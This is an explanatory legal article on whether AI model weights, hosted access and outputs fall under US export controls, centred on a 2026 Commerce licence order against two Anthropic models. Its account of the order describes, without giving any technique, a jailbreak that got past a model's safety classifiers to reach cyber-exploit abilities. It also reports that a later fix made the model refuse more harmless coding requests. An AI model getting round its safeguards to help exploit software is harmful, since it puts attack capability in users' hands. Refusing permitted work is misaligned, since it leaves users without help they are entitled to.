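# Are AI model weights and services controlled technology under US export law?

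## How US export control works, and where an AI model might fit

United States export control law restricts sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, and in some cases to foreigners inside the United States. Most civilian products fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and an AI model does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The core of a model is its weights, a file of learned numbers. Most customers never receive that file. They use the model over the internet while it runs on the provider's servers, and they receive only its answers.

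As of December 2026, no entry on the Commerce Department's control list names model weights. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the only such entry on 19 November. No court has ruled on whether the export rules cover model weights or the use of a hosted model. The question matters in practice because in June 2026 Commerce required a licence, by private letter, for foreign access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

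### The statute and the agency

The EAR draw their authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Congress passed in 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. ECRA gives the President the power to regulate exports and requires him to exercise it mainly through Commerce, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit agency. Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, grants or refuses licences, and investigates violations. ECRA also allows BIS to change the regulations without first publishing a draft for comment, and BIS relied on that power to issue its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

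Older descriptions of the system name the Export Administration Act of 1979 as the main authority for the EAR. ECRA has since replaced it, according to BIS's *Is your export activity subject to the EAR?*. The 1979 act was temporary, and when it lapsed, presidents kept the EAR in force by executive order under an emergency-powers law. In July 2025, BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the EAR, still gave the 1979 act as the statute that the regulations mainly implement.

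*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes Commerce's regime alongside those of two other departments. The State Department licenses exports of weapons, and the Treasury enforces sanctions against particular countries, companies and people. Commerce deals with "dual-use" items, meaning commercial products that also have military or similar uses, but its jurisdiction also covers purely civilian goods. A general-purpose AI model on sale to the public would ordinarily fall under Commerce.

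Violations can lead to civil or criminal proceedings. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips risked breaking the rules, and listed penalties including imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Loss of export privileges also affects others, because the EAR restrict their dealings with anyone under a BIS denial order. A company also commits a violation if it goes ahead with a transaction knowing that a breach is about to occur. These penalties give an AI lab that is unsure whether a rule covers its model a strong reason to act as if it does.

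### The questions an exporter asks

An exporter works through the EAR as a series of questions, and the answer to an early one can end the inquiry.

The analysis begins with jurisdiction, meaning whether the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers every item located in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from some listed exclusions. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value (generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations), or if their makers relied on certain US technology, software or equipment.

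The exclusions from the EAR matter more for AI than for most industries. The EAR does not cover items that another agency exclusively controls, printed books, published information and software, or information and software that come out of fundamental research and are intended for publication. It also does not cover information that falls outside its definition of "technology". But a company that decides to keep its research results proprietary loses the research exclusion. Unpublished weights on a server in the United States are therefore subject to the EAR by default, provided that they are technology or software.

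The next step is to classify the item. The Commerce Control List describes items by their technical characteristics and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The letter in the number shows the type of item, with D for software and E for technology, so 5D002 covers encryption software and 5E002 covers encryption technology. Model weights were classified as technology, under 4E091. BIS deleted that entry in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

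Anything that is subject to the EAR but fits no ECCN is classified as EAR99. Exporters can usually ship EAR99 items without a licence.

BIS defends the length of the control list by arguing that precise technical criteria let exporters classify items themselves, while looser criteria would leave them dependent on officials' rulings. The list now has no criteria for model weights, so a lab has to depend on officials in much the way the list was meant to prevent. It can ask BIS for a classification, but the reply does not count as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR, which BIS treats as a separate matter.

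The exporter then has to look at the transaction. In the simplest case, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, whether the exporter ships a machine or emails a design. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. Because the rules still apply to an American item after it leaves the United States, a buyer in Germany may need to consult the EAR before reselling it to someone in Brazil or to someone else in Germany.

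A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as an export to Canada. "Release" means revealing the technology or source code, either by letting the person inspect something or by telling them in speech or writing. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which the machine runs.

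For this purpose, "foreign person" excludes green card holders, refugees and others in a protected class under immigration law. The older wording of the rule in University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* contains the same limit. An engineer on a temporary work visa is normally a foreign person.

The exporter next determines whether the transaction needs a licence. BIS describes four main sources of a licence requirement or prohibition. First, the item's ECCN, checked against a chart of countries, may mean that it needs a licence for its destination. Second, the intended use or user may trigger a licence requirement, whatever the item's classification. Third, almost everything sent to an embargoed destination such as Cuba needs a licence. The fourth source is orders against particular persons, along with the general ban on proceeding with a transaction that one knows will break the rules.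 If a licence requirement applies, an exception in the regulations may remove the need to apply for one.

Export controls on advanced AI chips can depend on where the chips are going or on how they will be used. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the same rule that deleted the entry for model weights, added a licence requirement for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any country, even one that needs no destination licence, if the exporter knows that they will sit in a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing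 performance", BIS's measure of computing power.

The rule is about remote use of chips. It does not put a comparable written control on remote use of a model.

### "Subject to the EAR" and "controlled"

An item is subject to the EAR if BIS has jurisdiction over it. It is controlled, in the sense used here, if sending it to at least some destinations, users or uses requires a licence. Much commentary on AI and export law confuses the two, although BIS warns that being subject to the EAR "should not be confused with licensing or other requirements". An office chair made in Ohio, for example, is subject to the EAR, but it is classified as EAR99 and a dealer can normally ship it to France without a licence. Only a relatively small share of the exports within BIS's jurisdiction require a licence application.

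A lab does not need a licence to send an American model's weights abroad merely because they are of US origin. If the weights are subject to the EAR but no ECCN describes them, they are EAR99, and they need no licence for most destinations and customers.

Export law can still apply to weights despite the missing ECCN. Cremean points out that unlisted items of US origin remain under the controls on end uses and end users. Three of the ten general prohibitions in the EAR work through the control list. The other seven forbid certain kinds of conduct and, unless the text provides otherwise, apply to every item subject to the EAR, listed or not. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that certain transactions now need a licence. Because BIS has jurisdiction over these items, it can later require a licence for one that doesn't need it now.

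If an item is not subject to the EAR, its lack of an ECCN does not matter, because BIS has no jurisdiction over the item and so cannot require a licence for it. However, the EAR also restrict certain conduct by US persons, such as support for nuclear or chemical weapons programmes, wherever those persons are.

### Weights, access and answers

Exporting "an AI model" can mean exporting its weights, access to the running system, or what the system produces. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, distinguishes the three, and the legal difficulty arises at a different point for each.

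The weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Together with the architecture, which specifies how the calculations fit together, they make up the whole functioning model. Anyone with a copy of both can run the model on suitable hardware, alter it or pass it on, and the lab that trained it has no technical means of recalling the copy. Weights resemble the things export law has long dealt with, in that someone either has them or does not. But they are hard to classify, because a file of billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read like a blueprint fits awkwardly under "technology" and is not obviously "software" either.

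With hosted access, a customer sends prompts to the provider's servers and gets answers back, but doesn't get a copy of the model or see its weights, architecture or source code. The provider can end this access at any time. Even if BIS defined weights and wrote a new ECCN for them, it would still be unclear whether someone who only sends prompts has received what the ECCN describes. That depends on whether the transaction counts as an "export" or "release".

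Outputs are the text, computer code or images that the model returns. Unlike the weights, they are sent to the customer abroad, and whether export law restricts them depends on their content. It does not restrict a cake recipe, but it might restrict detailed instructions for making a controlled component, whether they come from a model or a human engineer. Harvard Law Review credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with suggesting that individual answers could count as "technology" on this basis. Each answer would have to be assessed separately, and a controlled answer would not by itself make the whole model a controlled item.

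### Four test cases

Four simple cases separate these problems. Each involves an American lab and a powerful model, and none assumes that anyone involved means harm.

In case (a), the lab copies its model's closed (unpublished) weights to a server in Ireland. The file leaves the United States, so this looks like an export in the plainest sense, but it is uncertain whether the weights are technology or software. If they are either one, they are subject to the EAR, and the lab must classify them and check whether Ireland, the recipient or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. If they are neither, the basis for BIS's jurisdiction is in doubt.

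Under BIS's definitions, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the material stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a set standard, and no one intentionally stores the material in a country under a US arms embargo. Sender and recipient may be the same person, so the exclusion would seem to suit a lab moving its own files. But a server ordinarily has to decrypt weights to run the model, which raises the question of whether the exclusion still protects the lab after decryption.

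In case (b), an engineer who is a foreign national handles the same weights at the lab's office in San Francisco. Nothing leaves the country, so the lab has exported something only if the deemed-export rule applies. If the engineer has a green card, the rule does not apply, because green card holders are not foreign persons. If the engineer is on a work visa, the answer could depend on how weights are classified, because the rule covers technology and source code but not object code. That classification hardly matters for the server in Ireland. It is also unclear whether copying, moving or loading a file of numbers reveals anything to the person who does it.

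In case (c), a developer in Canada sends prompts to the model, which runs on servers in the United States, and receives answers. The weights never move. The question is whether the lab has exported the model, exported only some text, or provided a service to a customer abroad. Canada is not an embargoed or otherwise suspect destination, so the case isolates the question of what counts as an export. The example is realistic because the June 2026 letter extended to foreign persons of every nationality, including Canadians.

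In case (d), the lab posts the weights on a public website for anyone to download. BIS treats unclassified technology and software as published, and generally as outside the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. The regulations list posting on an open website as one way to publish. The lab's terms of use may complicate this, since some developers let anyone download a model but limit how people may use it or pass it on. A harder question is whether the government can require a licence for the act of publication itself, since the weights may be subject to the EAR until they are posted and may be permanently outside it afterwards.

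## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Commerce's order to Anthropic, an is-informed letter dated 12 June 2026, raised several of these problems. It applied to sending the company's models abroad and to releasing them to foreign engineers in its own offices. Both sides also treated it as applying to customers who only typed prompts. A second letter, on 26 June, relaxed the licence requirement for some users of one model, and a third withdrew it on 30 June.

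### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic split the release because the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop the public from using that ability. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model from answering requests that look dangerous.

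A jailbreak is a way of getting round such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one while testing Fable 5. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. The government heard about it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June in a call with White House officials that was already planned on another subject. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

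The government had known the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company went further and said the government had approved the deployment. Both claims come from Anthropic's side.

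An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models stayed up. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

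### What the June 12 letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter required a licence for only two of the company's models, "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted by Harvard Law Review. Lutnick did not mention individual answers from the models, or say which controlled items those answers might help someone make.

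The requirement covered every kind of transfer that the EAR recognise. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, and for any deemed export, including a release to its own foreign employees. The letter also covered deemed reexports, which are releases made abroad to someone from a third country.

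Lutnick required a licence for "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The same requirement therefore applied to a Canadian hospital and a Chinese military laboratory.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal authorities Lutnick relied on. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.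 Whether either provision can support a worldwide licence requirement is a separate legal question.

Press reports seem to disagree about whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports could be true if Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires but gave no evidence of it. Anthropic likewise said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

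The requirement was to last "until further notice", which in practice meant until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. In the meantime, Anthropic could apply for individually validated licences, which BIS grants case by case, through the agency's online portal. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

### Why everyone lost access

The letter did not require a licence for American citizens in the United States to use Fable 5, but they lost access too. Anthropic had shut the model off for the public by about 10 p.m. on 12 June. It also suspended Mythos 5 but kept its older models available.

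Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, according to Axios. Blocking particular countries would not have been enough, because the new requirement also depended on each user's legal status. An internet address may show that a customer is in Chicago, but not whether she is a citizen, a permanent resident or a visiting student. Because a wrong guess could bring criminal penalties, the safe course was to shut off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown describes the problem as one of short notice, so a provider with months to prepare might be able to screen at least its business customers.

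Lutnick seems to have intended the shutdown. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called him that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. His reply suggests that Anthropic was not overreacting to a narrower order. Officials had asked the company that morning to withdraw the new model. When it refused, Commerce used a licence requirement for foreigners to cut off Americans' access to both models as well.

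The order also affected Anthropic's work, because many of its employees were born abroad and need access to its models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that restricting foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and described the export control as a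 reluctant last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak existed, but in its statement of 12 June it called the finding narrow. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow ones. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

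In a later account, published on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. But it said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It also said that several less capable models could identify all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

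Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If the danger lies in what the underlying model can do, even a minor jailbreak is a warning, because only the safeguards keep the public from a very capable hacking tool. Anthropic instead compared what users had actually obtained through this jailbreak with what they could get elsewhere. Both positions can be reasonable, but only Anthropic's came with public test results. Those results do not support Sacks's description of a cyber weapon, but Anthropic ran the tests itself. A US official said that the government had done its own testing, but Axios reported no results from it.

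Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

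Officials may have had other concerns. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions US worries that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. That concern fits the letter's stated ground, foreign military intelligence, better than a jailbreak found by an American company does. Anthropic and the government had also clashed earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. These events gave Anthropic's supporters reason to suspect retaliation, but they do not show that the security concern was invented.

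### The partial release of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order, at first online and then at the Commerce Department on 15 June. A US official told Axios that the company argued it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. The National Security Agency and Commerce's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), disagreed and demanded more fixes.

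On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, requesting answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding, whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the requirement. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

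Lutnick sent his second letter on 26 June to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to the organisations listed in an annex, or to foreign nationals employed by those organisations or by Anthropic itself, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Because these were American organisations, the exemption mattered mainly for their foreign staff and any use abroad.

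The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, therefore, Anthropic still needed a licence to give its foreign engineers Fable 5, but not to give them the version with fewer safeguards. This makes some sense if the government was controlling who had access, since it had approved every organisation on the list and could not do the same for the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

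### The withdrawal and Anthropic's commitments

The third letter, dated 30 June and also addressed to Brown, ended the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, or for deemed exports and reexports.

Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three commitments, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The commitment on future models went beyond the original order, which had covered only two models. Lutnick also reserved the right to reconsider "should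 circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed version the same day. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. It offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

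The company had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refused more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's earlier changes as inadequate, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs fixing.

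Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained a restricted product. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for more Glasswing partners, including those abroad, though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

Published accounts differ on how long the episode lasted, partly because they cover different periods. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public had no access to Fable 5 for about 19 days, from the evening of 12 June to 1 July. The first partial relief came 14 days after the original letter, not one week as Mayer Brown reported.

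In September Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told an interviewer in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

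## Whether model weights are "technology" or "software"

The June 12 letter required a licence for two "models", a word that ECRA does not define. The statute lets Commerce control an "item", meaning a commodity, software or technology, so model weights must be one of these for export law to apply to them. BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025. That entry no longer exists, and listing weights under a technology heading never settled whether they meet the definition of technology.

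The choice between technology and software matters most for a lab's foreign staff. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so a foreign engineer's daily work with model weights could require a licence if the weights are classified as technology and none if they are classified as object code.

### The definitions

Under ECRA, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, technology "includes information, in tangible or intangible form", that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". The statute does not define software, source code or object code, so their definitions come from the regulations. In a 2024 law, the No Technology for Terror Act, Congress adopted the EAR's meanings of "technology" and "software", according to a note in the U.S. Code.

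BIS's *Part 772*, the EAR's glossary, defines technology much as ECRA does, but with a longer list of purposes. Information qualifies if it is needed to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, including design and prototype testing. "Production" includes manufacture, integration, assembly and quality control.

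Software consists of programs or microprograms, whether one or several, that someone has recorded in a tangible medium. A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into an executable form. A microprogram is a sequence of more elementary instructions kept in special storage inside the machine.

Source code and object code are two forms of a program. Source code is "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into something a machine can run. Object code is the executable version the system produces by compiling the source code. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes source code as what a programmer writes in a text editor or similar tool, and object code as the file of processor instructions that a compiler makes from it.

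### The word "models"

A note to the EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, alongside blueprints, formulae, tables and electronic media. The word does not refer to AI. Mayer Brown traces it in the EAR back to at least 1996, and it appeared in export law even earlier. In 1985 Congress amended the 1979 export act so that technology included information in tangible form, "such as models, prototypes, drawings" and blueprints, as the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014) records. A model in that list is a physical object, such as a scale model of an aircraft. BIS kept the word in its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, which was intended partly to bring BIS's terms closer to those in the State Department's weapons regulations.

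The word's age is not decisive, because a general term can cover later inventions. Weights might also count as "tables" or "electronic media". But the note only lists forms that technology can take. Whatever their form, weights must also be necessary to make or run an item. A drawing of a cat is not technology, because nobody needs it for either purpose.

### Weights as technology

Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because he sees them as "the actual technology item itself". He does not spell out the steps, but his argument requires that weights are information, that a working AI system is an item, and that nobody can operate the system without its weights. The weights would then be technology, because the EAR treat information necessary for an item's operation as technology.

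Few people would dispute that weights are information, but it is harder to say which item they are information for. The definition treats technology as information needed for some item, and the 1979 act excluded "the goods themselves", so the item cannot be the weights. If the item is the complete AI program, the weights look like part of the product rather than know-how about it. If they counted as technology because the program cannot run without them, a word processor's object code would count too, and the separate category of software would have little purpose.

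A defender of the technology reading can reply that the EAR already resolve that case, because a file of instructions meets the definition of software, while other information that an item needs to work falls under technology. This reply succeeds only if weights are not instructions. It also makes technology a very broad category, which would include the map data in a navigation system. Most such information would be EAR99, though, and would rarely need a licence.

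Weights also have a use that looks more like know-how, because developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an old one, or training its weights further on new data. Under another note to BIS's definition, a redesigned product counts as a new item, and the information behind the redesign is technology for developing or producing that item. A hospital needs a lab's weights to make a medical version of the lab's model. The word processor's object code is much less useful as a starting point for a new product.

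However, the hospital might get an equally good medical model by starting from another lab's weights. The first lab's weights are necessary only if the item is defined as a medical version of that lab's model. The argument about operation has the same problem. Fable 5's weights are necessary for running Fable 5, but not for running a capable coding assistant, because other models can do that job. Almost any information is necessary for an item described narrowly enough, and neither ECRA nor the EAR specifies how narrow the description should be.

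Under the statute, technology "includes" necessary information, so BIS could argue that other information qualifies too. The EAR's own definition uses "means", which is more restrictive. BIS would have a stronger legal position if it amended that definition than if it stretched it in a letter.

### "Necessary" and "required"

The EAR uses both "necessary" and "required", mostly for different purposes, although Mayer Brown describes it as using "required" where the statute uses "necessary". The word "necessary" appears in the definition of technology, so it helps determine whether something is technology at all. The control list uses the narrower term "required" to identify which technology is controlled.

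Technology or software is "required" only to the extent that it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels" or other controlled features of an item. BIS illustrates this with a hypothetical product X, which is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer using technologies A, B and C can make X run at only 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five.

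The example assumes that an exporter can separate the technologies that matter from the rest. A general-purpose AI model may learn chemistry, programming and French in the same training run, and the lab cannot simply remove the weights for chemistry and export the others. Even if a model helps engineers design a controlled product, its weights might resemble technologies A, B and C in the example, which make the work possible without taking the product over the threshold. To show that weights are "required", BIS would need evidence about a particular item and what its makers could achieve without the model.

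The two words overlap in one place, which gives Mayer Brown's reading some support. Under a note to the definition of "required", unclassified technology that is not on the State Department's weapons list is subject to the EAR if it is "required" for a commodity or software that is subject to the EAR. The note deals mainly with how State and Commerce divide their work. It gives one way for technology to come under BIS's jurisdiction and does not exclude others.

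Mayer Brown also observes that the June 12 letter did not identify any item that the two Anthropic models were necessary or required to develop, produce or use. The seriousness of this omission depends on Commerce's theory, which Lutnick did not explain. He may have regarded the models as technology for building cyber weapons, in which case Commerce would have had to identify a type of weapon or hacking tool and show that its makers needed these models. Anthropic's finding that other models could identify the same software flaws would count against that claim.

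Lutnick may instead have regarded the weights as technology for running the models. The item would then be fairly obvious, and the failure to name it would be a smaller defect. But the letter used the word "models", and this theory fits a control on weights better. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce has not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

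### Weights as software

The argument that weights are software starts from the definition of a program as a sequence of instructions. Weights determine how the computer responds to each prompt, so on this view they are instructions, and a file that stores them is software. Some writers already use the word this way. Cremean, for example, describes the existing controls on closed-weight AI as controls on "AI software".

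The main objection to calling weights software is that the instructions are in a separate program, the inference code. That code makes the machine multiply and add numbers in a certain order, and the weights supply many of those numbers. BIS makes a similar distinction in a definition it uses for sensors. A device has "user-accessible programmability" if its user can insert, modify or replace programs, but "entry of parameters" alone does not count. This is only an analogy, since a person adjusting a sensor enters far fewer parameters than a language model contains. Still, it shows that the EAR do not treat every number that affects a machine's behaviour as a program.

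Supporters of the software reading can answer that weights do much more than ordinary settings. The same inference code can run several models of the same design, and replacing the weights may turn a translator into a coding assistant. They can also argue that a file doesn't have to be executable on its own to count as instructions. BIS's definition of a "part program", which directs automated machine tools, covers instructions prepared as input data for a computer to process.

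A part program, however, is an ordered set of instructions, and an engineer could in principle point to the line that moves the cutting tool. A language model's weights contain no comparable line for translating a verb or correcting a bug, so a file of weights alone does not fit the definition's wording, "a sequence of instructions", well.

Weights fit the "software" category better if the lab supplies them with the inference code. The package is then software that contains data, like a video game with its maps. BIS took a comparable approach in January 2020, when it created a temporary software entry for a program that analyses geospatial images. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, the program trained a neural network to detect an object and then used the trained network to find that object in images. BIS left the corresponding technology entry empty.

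The 2020 entry is a limited precedent because BIS described the program's function and did not classify the network's weights on their own. The entry also leaves open whether packaging changes how weights are classified. If weights are technology when sent alone but software when sent with code, a lab could change their legal status by adding code to the package. BIS could avoid that result by classifying the parts of a package separately, but the definitions do not require it to.

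### Weights as object code

A lab that employs foreign engineers has a reason to go further and argue that weights are object code, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Under this argument, training is like compiling. Engineers write training code, a computer processes it with a large amount of data, and the result is a file that machines can use but people cannot read.

Training a model differs from compiling a program. A compiler translates existing instructions, so the object code of a tax program carries out steps that a programmer wrote. The code that trains a language model contains no steps for answering tax questions, and the model acquires that ability mostly from its data. The processor also does not execute the weights; it executes the inference code, which reads them. Weights therefore meet neither part of BIS's definition of object code, because they are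 not in executable form and no programming system compiled them from source code.

The lab might instead appeal to the exemption's likely purpose. Someone who receives only object code can run a program without learning much about how it works, and someone who opens a file of weights learns even less. But someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model and turn it into something else, which object code usually does not allow. In this respect weights are closer to source code, which programmers normally work from when they change a program. Yet they do not fit the definition of source code well, because a list of learned numbers is hardly a "convenient expression" of a process.

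Technology is the best of these readings for a file of weights on its own, though largely because the others fit worse. That argument is incomplete, because nothing in ECRA guarantees that every valuable file belongs to one of its classes. The remaining class, commodities, is of little help to BIS. It covers any "article, material, or supply" other than technology and software, which describes a disk in a parcel better than a transmission over the internet.

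### The first two test cases

The table applies these readings to case (a), the closed weights that a lab copies to Ireland, and case (b), the foreign engineer who handles them in San Francisco. It assumes she is on a work visa.

| If weights are... | (a) Copy to Ireland | (b) Engineer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Deemed export, if there is a release |
| Source code | Export | Deemed export, if there is a release |
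| Object code, or software that is not source code | Export | No deemed export |
| None of these, and not a commodity | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Whether the weights count as technology or software makes little difference to the copy sent to Ireland, which is an export either way. The weights of a general-purpose model would normally be EAR99 in both cases, so the lab could send them to its own Irish server without a licence, unless it knew of a prohibited user or use or had received a letter from BIS. A specialised model would need closer review because it might perform a function that an existing software entry describes, or be "required" for a product on the list.

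Whether weights are technology or software can matter once they are in Ireland. ECRA's definition of a reexport includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. Letting a Brazilian engineer in Dublin study the weights could therefore be a deemed reexport to Brazil if they are technology, but not if they are object code. The lab would have to consider a deemed reexport separately from the original shipment.

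For the engineer in San Francisco, the classification can decide the case. If weights are technology, the lab must also ask whether it has released them to her. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is "probably a technology release". This is persuasive for a researcher who examines or fine-tunes the weights, but less so for a technician who only starts a copying job, because a release has to reveal the technology to someone.

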